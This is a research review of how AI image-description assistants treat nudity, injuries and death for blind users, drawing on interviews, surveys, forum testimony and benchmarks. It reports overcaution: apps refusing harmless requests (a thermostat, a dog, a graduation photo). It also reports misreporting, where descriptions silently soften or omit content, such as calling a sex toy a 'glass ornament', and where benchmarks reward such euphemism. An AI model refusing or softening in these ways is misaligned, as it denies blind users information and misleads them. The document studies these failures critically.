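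### "Is the person naked?"

Stangl, Morris and Gurari (2020), in *Person, Shoes, Tree. Is the Person Naked?*, interviewed 28 blind and low-vision people in the United States, aged 18 to 67. In interviews of 75 minutes to two hours, participants used their own phones to visit three to five places where they expected to find pictures, and explained what they would want to know about each picture. The researchers sorted the answers by source, including news sites, Facebook, shopping and online dating.

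The title comes from a woman's complaint about Facebook's automatic descriptions. She said they sometimes included only "person, shoes, and trees", and she wondered whether the person was naked, or perhaps wearing nothing but shoes and standing on top of a tree. Her complaint was about sparse descriptions, but her question applies to censored ones too. If a description mentions shoes but no other clothes, the listener can't tell whether the person is wearing nothing else or the description left the other clothes out.

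Participants wanted different details depending on where they found the picture. On news sites they wanted to know why the editor had chosen it. One pointed out that a news organisation might take 1,500 pictures of a protest and publish two. Another said that in a news story he sometimes wanted to know whether people were smiling or "had tears rolling down their faces". On Facebook, participants asked for expressions and body language, partly to decide how to respond. When shopping for clothes, they asked about the model's body shape. None of the 28 had ever visited a dating site, but they guessed that they would want to know about hair, build, tattoos and anything unusual that would be obvious to a sighted person.

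These answers suggest that a blind reader would want the wounded man's expression and some account of what had happened to him, but they don't directly show that the reader would want to hear about the cut. The study lists many details that at least one participant thought important, but the list has no entry for injury, death or nudity, and its entry for damage refers to objects. Participants may not have cared about such pictures, or the subject may not have come up.

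They also disagreed about how much to include. One woman wanted as many details as possible and said she would rather be on "sensory overload". Another no longer had time to hear that a bird was flying over the people in a news picture. Some saw having everything available as a matter of justice, while others found too much information distracting or boring. Stangl and colleagues chose not to count how many participants held each view, and they did not publish the ratings they collected because people had given the same score for very different reasons.

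In a follow-up study, *Going Beyond One-Size-Fits-All Image Descriptions*, Stangl, Verma and colleagues (2021) again interviewed 28 people, this time looking at the user's purpose as well as the picture's source. According to a summary in *Context Matters for Image Descriptions for Accessibility* (2022), participants wanted some details in every situation, including who was in the picture, their facial expressions and the type of place, but wanted others, such as hair colour, only in certain situations. Masking faces therefore removes details that blind people want almost regardless of why they are looking.

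The finding about purpose also makes a fixed level of detail for injuries hard to defend. Someone skimming the news may be content with "an injured man", but a blind woman who thinks the man might be her brother needs much more detail.

*Investigating Use Cases of AI-Powered Scene Description Applications* (2024) observed that no standard for a good description had emerged, so its researchers asked users how satisfied they were and how far they trusted each description, and scored its accuracy themselves. A description that left out something sensitive could do well on all three measures. "A man sits on a kerb" is accurate even if it omits the man's wound, and a listener who doesn't know about the wound has no reason to be dissatisfied or suspicious.

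### Asking an AI and not a relative

Sharma, Ide and colleagues (2025) dealt more directly with sensitive pictures in *Before, I Asked My Mom, Now I Ask ChatGPT*. They held hour-long Zoom interviews with 21 blind adults in the United States between November 2024 and January 2025. Fourteen were totally blind and seven had some light perception. The researchers recruited participants through the mailing lists of organisations for blind people and accepted only those who already used generative AI. They asked how participants managed their privacy in six situations, such as checking their appearance or posting photographs.

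One participant had used an AI to read a pregnancy test and explained, "I didn't want to rely on someone else to help with something so personal." The AI reported a positive result several times. The participant, by then stressed, kept taking pictures until it reported a negative result, and felt relieved.

The researchers present this as an example of how much people value handling such things alone, even when the results vary. It is also rather worrying, because the account doesn't establish that the last answer was right. Refusing to read the test would have prevented false reassurance, but the participant would have had to show it to someone else.

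One participant used Be My AI and ChatGPT to understand the written report of her mammogram, not the scan itself. Previously, she would have made another appointment or phoned her sister to pass the question on to her brother-in-law. She said she "liked the idea of being private", and with the AI neither relative had to know she had a question about her breasts.

When participants discussed their own bodies, they mostly talked about clothes. One woman checks pictures of herself before posting them, in case a bra is hanging behind her. She used to send them to her mother or a friend to check. Another recalled that Aira, a service whose employees describe what a blind person's camera shows, had once "saved" her when her bra was showing. She had considered using an AI app for such checks, but first wanted a guarantee of complete privacy and something like empathy. Most of the 21 participants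 did not use AI to manage their appearance. Some relied on touch, and others asked friends or family.

Not everyone wanted to replace people with software. One woman avoided AI for medical records and instead asked relatives, or Aira employees who had signed confidentiality agreements. Another used it for tax documents at night because she didn't want to wake her family and wouldn't show such papers to a volunteer. She said she trusted AI more than volunteers, but not more than her family. How much a refusal harms users therefore depends heavily on whom they would otherwise have to ask.

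A few participants complained about cautious filters. One said that some descriptions avoid potentially sensitive language so much that they "leave out useful context". Her example was a photograph that the AI described as "two people", without saying which was Jennifer and which was Rita, or mentioning skin tone or gender. She also said she understood the privacy concerns. Sharma and colleagues conclude that broad safety filters may conflict with what blind users need.

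Her complaint is about names and appearance, so it isn't good evidence about nudity or wounds. No participant quoted in the study reports that an assistant refused to read a medical test or describe a body. The study shows that some blind people ask an AI intimate questions, and why they do. It can't show how many do, because it had 21 participants, all of them AI users, and the researchers warn that the group may not represent blind people in general.

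### When a company keeps the picture

A larger study comes from the American Foundation for the Blind, a US non-profit. *Innovation for Access* (Hanuschock and Silverman, 2026) draws on a 2025 survey of 1,735 US adults, 1,070 of whom had a disability. It analyses the answers of 622 people who used AI to turn pictures into text, including 290 who were blind or had low vision.

In the survey, 79 percent of blind and low-vision people used AI in this way, though people who take part in a survey about AI may use it more than others do. Half of those users did so at least daily, compared with 9 percent of the sighted users. The blind and low-vision users mainly used it to read text (93 percent), but 78 percent also used it to describe photographs. A refusal that mildly annoys an occasional sighted user can therefore affect something many blind people rely on every day.

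The survey asked users whether they would prefer an AI or a human to read sensitive information to them. If the tool neither saved nor shared the images, 60 percent of both disabled and non-disabled users preferred the AI. If the tool would share the images with a technology company, that fell to 17 percent of disabled users and 28 percent of non-disabled users.

So blind people don't simply prefer machines for private matters. The disabled group also included sighted people with other disabilities, and the question was about reading sensitive information, not describing pictures of bodies. Still, people who don't want a company to receive their bank statement seem unlikely to mind less about a nude photograph. For many of them, an assistant that described every picture frankly but passed the images to a company would be little better than one that refused, because they would still go to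 a person.

One participant in the survey, who was sighted and had a physical disability, accepted parental controls but wanted to have "virtually any photo described" without the AI declining because of adult content. Sighted people also use these descriptions, so refusals affect them too, but this comment isn't evidence of what blind people want.

When blind and low-vision participants suggested improvements, they mainly asked for easier ways to take pictures, new features (including more control over the level of detail), better accuracy and more privacy. None of the participants Hanuschock and Silverman quote complained about refusals of adult images. A deaf or hard-of-hearing participant made the closest comment, writing of automatic captions, "Do not censor captioning", even where the audience may include children.

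The published findings don't include a refusal rate. The lack of complaints may mean that blind users seldom encounter refusals, have more pressing problems, don't notice softened descriptions, or would rather not mention explicit pictures in a survey.

### The argument on AppleVis

Blind users discussed explicit pictures much more openly in the comments on AppleVis' *Introducing Be My Eyes' Virtual Volunteer* (2023), a podcast episode about the app that became Be My AI. They argued in September 2023, while the app was still in testing and its treatment of faces kept changing. A few people wrote most of the comments and nobody checked what they reported, so the thread is testimony from some determined users and can't show what blind people in general think.

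After the app declined his request about a photo of his wife in a bikini, one man wrote that blind people have "just as much right to adult content" as sighted people. He objected to people who know nothing about blindness deciding what was appropriate for him. Another commenter complained that companies were acting like parents, and a third said the issue was who decides, not the content. Two people suggested a switch that would let users allow adult content, and the man who had asked about the bikini photo said he would happily pay for unmoderated descriptions.

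Others thought the matter was unimportant, or at least not worth a fight. One believed that the app should describe anything the human eye can see, but he called explicit pictures an "edge case" and said the descriptions were already better than anything blind people had before. He also expected companies to be cautious, since one offended person could start a damaging news story. Another feared that a single article about a child using the app to look at an older brother's magazine could lead to severe restrictions on the technology. They gave these as reasons for patience and didn't claim that the refusals were right.

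Opinions also shifted during the week. One commenter agreed with the demand for access on 9 September but didn't care enough to do anything about it. Two days later the same person argued that there should be nothing wrong with describing sexual images, and by 13 September was calling for a legal right to them.

The main opponent, who had been sighted for 35 years, thought it would be "absolutely weird" for an AI to describe adult material to him. He called Be My AI a family app and told the critics to build their own. Another commenter replied that the terms of service required users to be over 17. But the opponent also used the app on dating profiles, and he was annoyed when it blocked the kinds of photos it had described the week before, including shirtless ones of himself. He wrote that finding out what a possible partner looks like is "a very personal thing" that blind people should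 be able to do on their own. Both he and his critics wanted privacy from sighted helpers, but they disagreed about which pictures that should cover.

One commenter on AppleVis reported that the app had called a glass dildo a "glass ornament" and "absolutely wouldn't describe the shape". The commenter thought the app was being evasive, and may well have been right. A glass sex toy can look decorative, so the label could have been an ordinary mistake, but that wouldn't easily explain why the app didn't describe the shape. The answer did no harm to the commenter, who already knew what the object was, but someone who had found it in a shared flat would have been left believing it was an ornament.

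Many of the refusals had nothing to do with sex. The app refused to describe a dog, citing community guidelines, then described it from a nearly identical photograph. When a man in a freezing hotel room asked how to turn up the heating, the app replied only that a safety constraint prevented it from telling him. He called a volunteer, who found that the thermostat had simple raised, arrow-shaped buttons.

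The app blocked other people's images, including a graduation photograph and a grandmother's birthday card, because they might contain "sensitive content". This happened during the trouble over faces, so it is little evidence of how the app would have treated nudity or injury. But the vague explanation misled the owner of the graduation photograph, who suspected a new feature of his phone and checked his privacy settings before others told him the problem was elsewhere.

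On 14 September 2023, a commenter who had been following Be My Eyes' testing channel wrote that the company understood why people wanted adult descriptions and was trying to make them possible, though not quickly. This account is second-hand and doesn't commit the company to anything.

### What the omissions cost

Few people in these studies report both that an assistant withheld something and what happened next. Establishing what people lose without a kind of description requires such reports, because showing that they want it isn't enough. The evidence is much better for some losses than for others.

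The best documented consequence of omission is having to ask another person. When the app refused to help with the thermostat, a trivial matter, the man had to call a stranger. Sharma and colleagues describe more serious cases from before AI, when a question about a mammogram might pass through two relatives. Some users wouldn't mind asking, such as the woman who preferred to show her medical records to people she trusted.

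Blind users may have nobody suitable to ask about an explicit picture. An editor at AppleVis wrote that he would rather show such a picture to an AI, because looking at it with a volunteer could be "quite traumatic". Another commenter expected that anyone who asked a volunteer would soon be banned from the app. Two people also reported that minors had answered their calls to Be My Eyes, including a volunteer who sounded about 12. If they were right, an assistant that refuses to describe an explicit picture and suggests calling a volunteer could expose a child to it.

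Blind people take health questions to AI, but the documented harm comes from wrong answers rather than omissions. In the survey by Hanuschock and Silverman, 61 of the 290 blind and low-vision users (21 percent) said that AI mistakes had hurt them, compared with 9 percent of sighted users. One participant asked for the directions on a tube of skin medicine, and the AI answered, "chew 4 tablets 2 times per day". This error arose from reading printed text, which few people would want an assistant to stop doing. Companies could cite such results as a reason for caution, but the error is little help in deciding whether an assistant should describe a rash.

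The survey asked about mistakes, so someone whose assistant had refused to describe a wound might reasonably have answered no. Such a refusal could plausibly delay treatment, for example if a man living alone can't find out that the skin around a cut has turned red. None of the participants quoted in these studies reports such a delay.

Blind users have described how omission affects their sexual lives, but no one has measured it. Commenters on AppleVis reported refusals and evasions they had encountered and explained what they were missing. One had no partner and asked why blind people shouldn't have the same access to pictures as sighted people. Another wrote that until then blind people had depended on partners and others to describe such things. A partner's description hardly helps someone who wants to look in private.

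Interviews may well understate this harm. On AppleVis, the main opponent mocked people who wanted explicit descriptions as sexually frustrated, and fear of similar ridicule could keep people from raising the subject with a researcher. Sharma and colleagues interviewed one man who mentioned that he sometimes had a "private magazine" lying around at home, but only because he didn't want an app's camera to capture it. The researchers were asking about privacy, so his answer doesn't show that he had no interest in having it described.

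No participant quoted in these studies describes receiving a nude photograph that an assistant then refused to identify, so the danger to people who receive unwanted pictures has only been argued, not shown. The evidence is better for pictures that blind people send. Stangl and colleagues cite earlier research in which blind people used descriptions to avoid sharing inappropriate images. In the later interviews, people checked photographs for a bra, a child or an apartment number. One woman worried that her pictures might show sensitive things belonging to her roommate.

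An assistant that softens its descriptions could defeat these checks. If it says "A woman smiles in a tidy bedroom" and leaves out the underwear on the chair, a blind user may post the photograph believing it is safe, and then be embarrassed by an omission meant to protect her. None of the interviewees reports that this happened.

For news pictures, the documented harm comes from missing descriptions, not censored ones. None of the descriptions participants found on news sites during the 2020 interviews had enough information for them to understand the picture. Some were just ".jpeg" or a long file name. One woman didn't mind because she was sure she could learn from the article what the picture showed. She would often be right, and an article about the wounded man probably mentions that he was hurt. A softened description therefore does less harm with a news photograph than with a private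 picture, which usually comes without an article.

Blind readers sometimes want a picture described so they can judge the article it accompanies. One participant wanted to know people's race because it helped her hold the news accountable for racial profiling. Photographs of casualties can also help readers judge the coverage. If a report plays down an attack and the assistant says only that "several people are lying on the ground", a blind reader can't tell that the picture contradicts the report.

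## How often assistants refuse or soften, and whether the user can tell

Nobody appears to have published a count of how often AI assistants leave out or soften nudity, injury or death when they describe pictures to blind people. Researchers have measured how often models refuse harmless requests about images and how well classifiers spot explicit content, and they have interviewed blind people about catching mistakes. The refusal tests are the most developed of these methods, but an assistant can pass them by answering, even if its description leaves out an injury.

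### Refusals of harmless requests

In *MOSSBench*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) put 300 harmless questions about images to 20 models. Some images only looked dangerous, such as one with a dinosaur sculpture. Others showed something harmful in order to oppose it, such as a poster against domestic violence. The rest came with questions that had an absurd harmful reading. For example, one image showed a girl holding a parrot, and the question was whether "it" could safely go in a cage. Models tended to interpret "it" as the girl.

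The web versions of Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o refused 76 percent and 2 percent of the questions, respectively. Claude 3 Opus refused only 31 percent when accessed through its developer interface. A model's refusal rate may therefore be a poor guide to how often an app built on it refuses.

Those models are long out of date, and later tests use different methods but still leave the refusal rate uncertain. *CSR-Bench* (2026) has 296 harmless image-text pairs in 16 categories, including educational questions about sensitive historical events. It scores both whether the model refuses and whether its answer is suitable and helpful, so it should catch some evasive replies.

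*The Uncontrolled Variable* (2026) reports that attaching a blank image to harmless written requests made models refuse the risky-sounding ones much more often, but had no effect on refusals of neutral ones. Text-only tests may therefore underestimate how often models refuse people who always attach a picture.

*VISTA* (2026) found that models differed widely in how often they refused requests about people's appearance. Phi-3.5-Vision refused between 49 and 65 percent of the time, depending on the ethnic group of the person shown, and Qwen2-VL between 35 and 51 percent. The other four models, including GPT-4o-mini, refused at most 2.2 percent of requests for any group. These figures count blank replies and generic disclaimers as well as explicit refusals. A blind user who gets a blank reply could easily mistake it for a fault in the app.

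*Visual Affect Analysis* (2026), a study of emotion, comes closest to testing assistants on sensitive photographs. It asked models to predict how viewers would feel about images from collections made for psychology experiments. GPT-4.1 blocked only explicit erotic scenes, nudity and exposed intimate body parts. Gemini 2.5 Flash also blocked corpses, accident victims, a bloodied child and severe cuts to the face or body. GPT-4.1 would therefore probably have accepted the newspaper photograph of the wounded man, while Gemini might have blocked it. But the study asked for emotion ratings rather than descriptions, and knowing which pictures were blocked doesn't show how often a blind user would have one blocked.

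### How often classifiers get it wrong

A classifier can fail a blind user by blocking a harmless picture or by missing an explicit one, so the user gets no warning. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) measured both errors on 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky, labelled by hand according to Bluesky's rules.

Among 1,000 random posts, 2.7 percent broke the rules. Bluesky's own moderation system flagged none of the harmless posts but found only 12 percent of the violations. Two general-purpose models were also tested with the full written policy. Gemini 3.5 found 67 percent of the violations, but 45 percent of the posts it flagged were harmless. GPT-5.6 found 58 percent, and 69 percent of the posts it flagged were harmless.

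False alarms make up a large share of the flags on random posts because violations there are so rare. The researchers also chose 1,000 unlabelled posts that closely resembled ones Bluesky had labelled, and about a third of these broke the rules. Among these posts, only 28 percent of GPT-5.6's flags were wrong, and it found 86 percent of the violations. If an app filtered every family photograph, its share of wrong flags would probably be closer to that for random posts.

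These figures combine nine labels, including rudeness and threats as well as nudity and graphic media, and cover the posts' text as well as their images, so they are not error rates for nudity alone. Piao and colleagues' classifier did much worse on self-harm than on sexual images, which is some evidence that errors differ by subject. Two models can also classify the same picture as unsafe but label it differently. Qwen 3.5 often labelled adult content "porn" when Gemma 4 had labelled it "sexual" or "figurative", which could matter in an app that blocks "porn" but describes images with the other two labels.

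Some models won't even classify a picture. *VModA* (2025) tested whether four vision-language models could judge if images were explicit, and counted each refusal as an error. The models were especially likely to refuse with pornography. GPT-4o usually answered, which the paper attributes to the prompt asking for a judgement and not for explicit text. A model that won't describe an unwanted picture may therefore still tell the person who received it what kind of picture it is.

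### When a faithful description fails the test

Some safety tests would penalise the description a blind user wants. *DUAL-Bench* (Ren, Nakov and Naseem, 2025) gave 18 models images containing only text, with the instruction "Describe the image." The text was either a harmful request or a harmless rewording of it. There were 1,200 of each, across 12 categories including violent crime, sexual content and self-harm.

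| Model | Refused, harmful text | Refused, harmless text | Gave the preferred answer to harmful text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.8% | 0.0% | 2.2% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 14.5% | 0.1% | 12.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 70.4% | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.9% | 0.0% | 3.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 70.3% | 12.7% | 0.7% |

The fall from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 suggests that refusals of this kind can drop steeply within one company's range of models. GPT-4.1's refusal rate also rose from 70 to 82 percent when the researchers put visual noise behind the text. Blind people's photographs are often untidy too, so assistants may refuse them more often than tests on clean images suggest, though nobody seems to have checked this with their photographs.

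The last column needs careful reading because Ren and colleagues wanted the model to describe the background, font and layout, warn about the harmful text, and not repeat it. GPT-5 did badly by that standard because it nearly always gave a direct answer. But a blind woman who has photographed a threatening anonymous letter wants to know what it threatens, and the researchers' preferred answer would not tell her. They acknowledge that users may have good reasons for wanting the words, such as helping somebody who has written about self-harm. They present their preferred answer as a compromise and leave the final choice to developers.

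The conflict is plainer in *REVEAL* (Jindal and Deshpande, 2025), a method for testing whether models produce harmful content in conversations about images. Jindal and Deshpande took pictures from Bing with safe search off, wrote conversations that gradually became more harmful, and had GPT-4o judge the answers against a written policy. The policy bars "sexual language" that describes or shows nudity, even without a sexual act, and another rule bars language that merely implies nudity. The violence policy bars describing injuries "in a graphic or detailed way".

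Suppose a blind user asks what has just arrived in a message, and the assistant answers, "A naked woman is lying on a bed." Under a literal reading of the policy, that answer breaks a rule, and one such answer makes the whole conversation a "defect". The plain description of the wounded man, with a deep cut and blood down to his belt, might also fail for being detailed. "A woman relaxes on a bed" and "He has had a hard day" would pass. Since neither is a refusal, an assistant that softened everything would do well on both of the test's measures, the defect rate (DR) and the refusal rate (RR). REVEAL combines them in a single index, for which lower is better:

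index = 2 × DR × RR / (DR + RR)

GPT-4o had a defect rate of 6.33 percent and a refusal rate of 0.92 percent in the longer conversations, so its index was 1.61 percent. An assistant could bring both rates close to zero by softening its descriptions, without telling a blind user anything more.

This argument is based on the rules rather than test results, because Jindal and Deshpande tested 2024 models in hostile conversations, not on requests from blind people. A judge might also decide that plainly saying somebody is naked isn't sexual language. The policy allows information about sexual health and biology, and developers can replace the policy with their own. But if a developer trained a model to score well under the original wording, softening descriptions would be an easy way to do so.

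### Softening that no one scores

Refusal tests, by contrast, can miss softened descriptions. Li and colleagues counted any direct attempt at an answer as compliance, however inaccurate, so "A man sits on a kerb" would count as a full answer about the newspaper photograph. *Compositional Unalignment* (2026) measured over-refusal by searching for set phrases, including "I'm sorry" and "I cannot". The paper warns that the list also catches some helpful answers, so its rates are upper bounds. This measure would count "I'm sorry, he has a deep cut on his chest" as a refusal, but not a reply that called him tired.

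Some safety methods omit content by design, without telling the user. *SafeR-CLIP* (2025) modifies CLIP, a component that converts images into numbers for a language model to use, so that less of an image's explicit content reaches the model. The paper includes captions of the same pictures before and after the change. In one pair, the original caption describes a naked woman on a bed, while the new one describes her lying with her head on a pillow, smiling and "relaxed and comfortable". In another, the original describes a man exposing himself, and the new one describes a man in a cowboy outfit beside a white car.

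These are selected examples, so they don't show how often this happens. But they are successes by the method's own standard, and a blind person sent either picture would take it for an ordinary portrait. A follow-up question might not help, because the language model may never have received the missing detail.

*GuardAlign* (Zhu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) masks parts of the image instead. It divides a picture into patches, compares each patch with descriptions of unsafe content, and blanks out close matches. With one model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, this cut unsafe responses on a standard test to 10.31 percent, from 16.98 percent with the best earlier defence. Accuracy on general questions about images rose slightly, from 78.51 percent without protection to 79.21 percent. Neither figure measures whether the user learns that part of the picture was missing.

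### What silence tells the listener

When an assistant refuses to describe an image, the user at least knows to ask elsewhere, but she has no such cue when it uses a euphemism or leaves something out without saying so. The picture also seems more harmless as the assistant leaves out more.

The size of the problem depends on how often the assistant mentions sensitive content when it is there. In an example with invented numbers, 30 percent of a set of unsolicited images contain nudity. The assistant mentions nudity in 60 percent of those images and never reports it in the others.

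Out of 1,000 images, 300 contain nudity. The assistant mentions it in 180 of them and is silent about the other 120. It is also silent about nudity in the 700 harmless images, because there is none to report. The user therefore hears 820 descriptions without any nudity in them, and 120 of those images, or 14.6 percent, contain it anyway. In general, if b is the share of images with nudity and m is the share of those in which the assistant mentions it:

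P(nudity given silence) = b(1 − m) / [b(1 − m) + (1 − b)]

| How often the assistant mentions nudity when present (invented) | Chance of nudity when it mentions none |
|---|---|
| 0% | 30% |
| 60% | 14.6% |
| 95% | 2.1% |
| 100% | 0% |

If an app mentions nudity in 60 percent of the nude pictures it describes, about one in seven of the pictures that sound harmless is a nude. At 95 percent, it is about one in 48. Someone deciding whether to open a picture on a shared screen might accept the second risk but not the first. She can't tell which risk she faces, because nobody has published how often her app mentions nudity.

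Now suppose, still with invented numbers, that the assistant openly refuses the 120 images it would otherwise have softened, and also refuses 35 harmless ones by mistake. Any picture it describes without mentioning nudity now contains none, and 77 percent of the pictures it refuses (120 of 155) contain nudity. The user loses descriptions of 35 harmless pictures, but she can rely on the descriptions she gets. Outside the example, she could infer less from a refusal, since the assistant could also be refusing because of a wound or a face.

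The chance that an image contains nudity the assistant didn't mention also depends on how common nudity is among the images the user receives. If only 1 percent contained nudity, as might be true of pictures from relatives, and the assistant mentioned it in 60 percent of those cases, an image described without any mention of nudity would have a 0.4 percent chance of containing it. Silent omission is most dangerous with pictures from strangers, because the recipient has the most reason to ask about those.

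### How blind people catch errors

Blind people question what apps tell them. For *Misfitting With AI*, Alharbi, Lor and colleagues (2024) interviewed 26 blind and low-vision people who regularly used visual assistance apps. Participants learned an app's weaknesses by trying it where they already knew the answer. One used Be My AI in a familiar bar and heard it list brands the bar didn't sell. Another felt a package that an app had called a possible ice pop and recognised corn on the cob.

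They also asked sighted people, particularly when a mistake would be serious, and compared apps. Comparing apps did not always show what was in the image. When one participant photographed a room, one app reported a clock and another a hat, and the participant was unsure whether either was there.

These methods work much less well for a sensitive photograph. A user can't tell by touching a phone whether the man on the screen is bleeding, and asking a sighted person means giving up privacy. The AppleVis commenter who objected to "glass ornament" already knew what the object was. One person Alharbi and colleagues interviewed avoided using AI to describe pictures or check clothes for stains because errors in those tasks were likely and hard to detect.

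Some participants counted it as an error when an assistant left something out without saying so. One complained that Seeing AI, Microsoft's app for blind users, would read the words next to a checkbox on a form without mentioning the checkbox. The words were correct, but the user didn't know there was anything to fill in. A description that mentions the kerb in a photo but leaves out the cut misleads the user in the same way.

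Repeated checking can fail as well. For *Everyday Uncertainty* (2025), Tang, Abdolrahmani and colleagues interviewed 20 blind screen-reader users and studied how a blind member of their team used AI. He tested Be My AI's answers about a radiator's panel by switching the buttons on and off and rewording his questions. He learned that the app had been getting details wrong only when he checked with his partner. For example, it had reported a green power button when the button had no light. He called this a "turning point" in how much he trusted the app.

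If careful questioning can miss an error that the app states outright, it is even less likely to expose something the app never mentions. Many of the people Tang and colleagues interviewed treated every answer as provisional. This is sensible, but it doesn't help them identify which descriptions to doubt when nothing in the wording suggests a problem.

Comparing models looks more promising. *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (2025) reports that blind users became more sceptical when they could hear how descriptions from several models differed. One participant in the interviews by Tang and colleagues already used a tool that gives two descriptions, and found that Claude's were sometimes more general and ChatGPT's more detailed. A listener who hears about a seated man from one model and a wounded man from another knows what to ask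 next, but she will be wrongly reassured if both models have been trained to leave out the same details.

Another approach lets people explore an image by touch, in layers, instead of hearing a single caption. *Beyond Being Accurate* (2026) cites earlier work in which this made blind participants more sceptical of AI errors. That scepticism is useful only if the person can then find out what the image shows.

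### An audit that would settle the rate

A better test would measure what an assistant leaves out, mostly using existing methods. The images in the tests above came from web searches, image generators, social media and rendered text. An audit for blind users should include photographs they have taken, with the consent of any adults who appear in intimate ones. Published news photographs and licensed medical images could supply much of the rest. Researchers could not lawfully collect sexual images of minors for this purpose, so the audit could not measure how assistants treat them.

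Each sensitive picture needs an ordinary one to compare it with, as similar as possible. For the wounded man, this could be a picture of the same man on the same kerb with a red sash across his chest, about as large and visible as the cut. If an assistant mentions the sash in 95 percent of such pictures and the cut in 60 percent (invented figures), a general habit of brevity can't explain the gap.

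Before seeing any answers, two sighted people would separately list the visible facts in each picture. For the newspaper photograph they might list the bare chest, the cut, the blood down to the belt, the open mouth and the damaged building. Blind people should help decide which facts matter, because a list could otherwise give the colour of the kerb the same weight as the wound. The main score is then:

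share stated = visible facts the description states / visible facts on the list

The raters could use the procedure from *PoSh* (2025), in which people compare a generated description with a correct one and mark mistakes and missing details. For this audit, they would also mark vague wording and any notice that the assistant had left something out. For example, "He has been through a difficult experience" would get no credit for describing the man's cut, and "I have left out the details of an injury" would count as a disclosed omission.

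A description may still omit a fact because the model failed to detect it. *It's trained by non-disabled people* (2025) found that the best model tested was only 75 percent accurate when captioning products in low-quality images. Auditors should therefore use pictures of matching quality and follow each description with a direct question, such as "Is there an injury on his chest?" They should ask the same question about the partner picture to catch a model that always answers yes.

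| Answer about an omitted cut | Result on the partner picture | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes, a deep cut." | Describes the sash | The model saw the cut and left it out at first |
| "I can't discuss that." | Describes the sash and answers the question | The model or a filter is withholding the cut |
| "No." | Misses the sash as well | The model could not see that part of the picture |
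| "No." | Describes the sash | Masking or safety training removed the cut, the model misread it, or the answer is false |

Resolving the last row requires inside access. A developer could switch off the masking or the safety-trained component and ask again.

Auditors should test the apps that blind people use as well as the underlying models, because Claude 3 Opus behaved differently on the web than through its developer interface. They should also repeat the test after major updates. A few hundred pictures of each type should be enough. If an assistant mentioned nudity in 60 percent of 400 explicit pictures, the margin of error would be about 5 percentage points either way. Auditors should test injury, death and medical images separately, because a model that reliably reports nudity may still describe a corpse vaguely.

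## Whether people can be protected without withholding the description

An audit could show how much an assistant leaves out, but the assistant's developer would still need ways to protect people that harm blind users less than a refusal does. An assistant can tell the user that it has left something out, or give a short notice and wait for the user to ask for more. Users can choose settings, mask parts of their own photographs, keep a picture on the phone, or call a person.

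### Saying what is missing

If an assistant tells the blind newspaper reader that the man has an injury and that it has left out the details, the reader knows roughly what the photograph shows. The blood doesn't take him by surprise, and the provider doesn't have to produce graphic text. But disclosing the omission doesn't help someone who needs the missing detail, such as a person who has photographed a pregnancy test to learn the result.

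Telling users that something was withheld is simplest when the model receives the whole picture, because the same model can leave out the detail and add the notice. It is harder when other software has already removed the content. On Azure, for example, the model can't indicate that Microsoft blurred a face unless the masking software also passes on a label. A filter that blocks the whole picture would have to send the app the type of content it detected, and the app's developer would have to turn that into a sentence. In either case, the notice can't cover content that the software failed to detect.

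Blind people differ on how specific such a notice should be. For *Understanding Emerging Obfuscation Technologies in Visual Description Services for Blind and Low Vision People*, Alharbi, Brewer and Schoenebeck (2022) interviewed 20 blind and low-vision adults in the United States and asked them to imagine that a description service had started automatically hiding anything personal, embarrassing or sensitive. Some would have accepted a notice as vague as "private content", while others wanted the object named, for example as a pill bottle. One, who has ADHD, expected to be distracted by wondering "what's so bad that I can't see it?" Experiments also suggest that vague warnings make people curious, so naming the kind of content is probably the better default.

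### A notice first, the detail on request

In a two-step description, the assistant names the kind of content in one line, then the user asks for the detail or moves on. Several of the people Alharbi, Brewer and Schoenebeck interviewed proposed versions of this themselves. One wanted the system to announce that it was hiding something, explain what it had detected, and let the user overrule it. Another imagined a dialog box reporting private information in a scanned document and asking whether to read it aloud or block it.

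Developers could build the second step in two ways. The model could write the whole description at once, with the app holding back the sensitive sentences until the user asks for them. Or the app could send the picture to the model again and request more detail. The model might refuse this second request, and a user who had accepted the offer of more detail would then hear "I can't help with this image." Holding back finished text avoids this, but it only works if the provider allows the model to write the sensitive sentences.

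Apple's VoiceOver, the iPhone's screen reader, already does something close to a two-step description. According to Apple's *Use VoiceOver Recognition on your iPhone or iPad*, it can describe images in apps and on the web, and it tells the user that an image has sensitive content before describing it. iDrop News' *iOS 14 Adds AI-Based VoiceOver Descriptions for Images* reports that users can also specify what VoiceOver does with such images.

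Sighted iPhone users have a similar feature. Apple's *About Sensitive Content Warning on Apple devices* explains that the phone blurs pictures that appear to contain nudity, gore or violence until the user selects "Show". Apple's *Sensitive image and video warnings* describes the feature as optional for adults, who turn it on themselves. Selecting "Show" reveals the whole photograph to a sighted person, but a VoiceOver user gets a description, which might still say only that a person is sitting outdoors. The feature therefore shows that a notice before a description is practical on an ordinary phone, but a notice doesn't guarantee a frank description.

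Many blind users might like the two-step format for other reasons. Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues found that participants often wanted an overview first and details afterwards. A woman whose app kept skipping sections of a restaurant menu suggested that it list the sections and then ask which she wanted. An overview of a photograph could work the same way, with "injury" as one of its headings. But another participant wanted the app to continue from the overview to the details without being asked. The median conversation in the study already took three turns, and the longest took 21, so pausing before describing each injury could become tiresome.

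### How little users can steer Be My AI

Users could avoid some of these pauses if they could say in advance how much they wanted to hear. When Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues studied Be My AI, it gave users almost no way to do this. Across 418 interactions, 55 in the lab and 363 in everyday life, the app began with its own general description. It had no control for answer length and didn't keep preferences between conversations.

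Participants had more influence once a conversation was under way. One man found that the app still took his stated purpose into account when he added more pictures. A woman who wanted to know what was near an object told the app that she was blind and couldn't see what was in the frame, and it then described the surroundings more fully. Neither method could change the first description.

One participant began breaking his requests into small questions after the AI left out elements it treated as "inappropriate". He had wanted it to describe everything visible "as objectively and neutrally as possible".

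Someone who receives pictures from strangers could turn his method into a checklist and ask each time whether anybody in the picture is naked, injured or dead. This might reveal some details the assistant left out without saying so, but a leading question might also prompt an assistant that agrees too readily to confirm an injury that isn't there. When the app gave the price of a dog bed as $699.90, another participant asked whether it was actually $69.99. The app gave correct answers after challenges like this, but the researchers couldn't tell whether it had checked the picture again or simply agreed.

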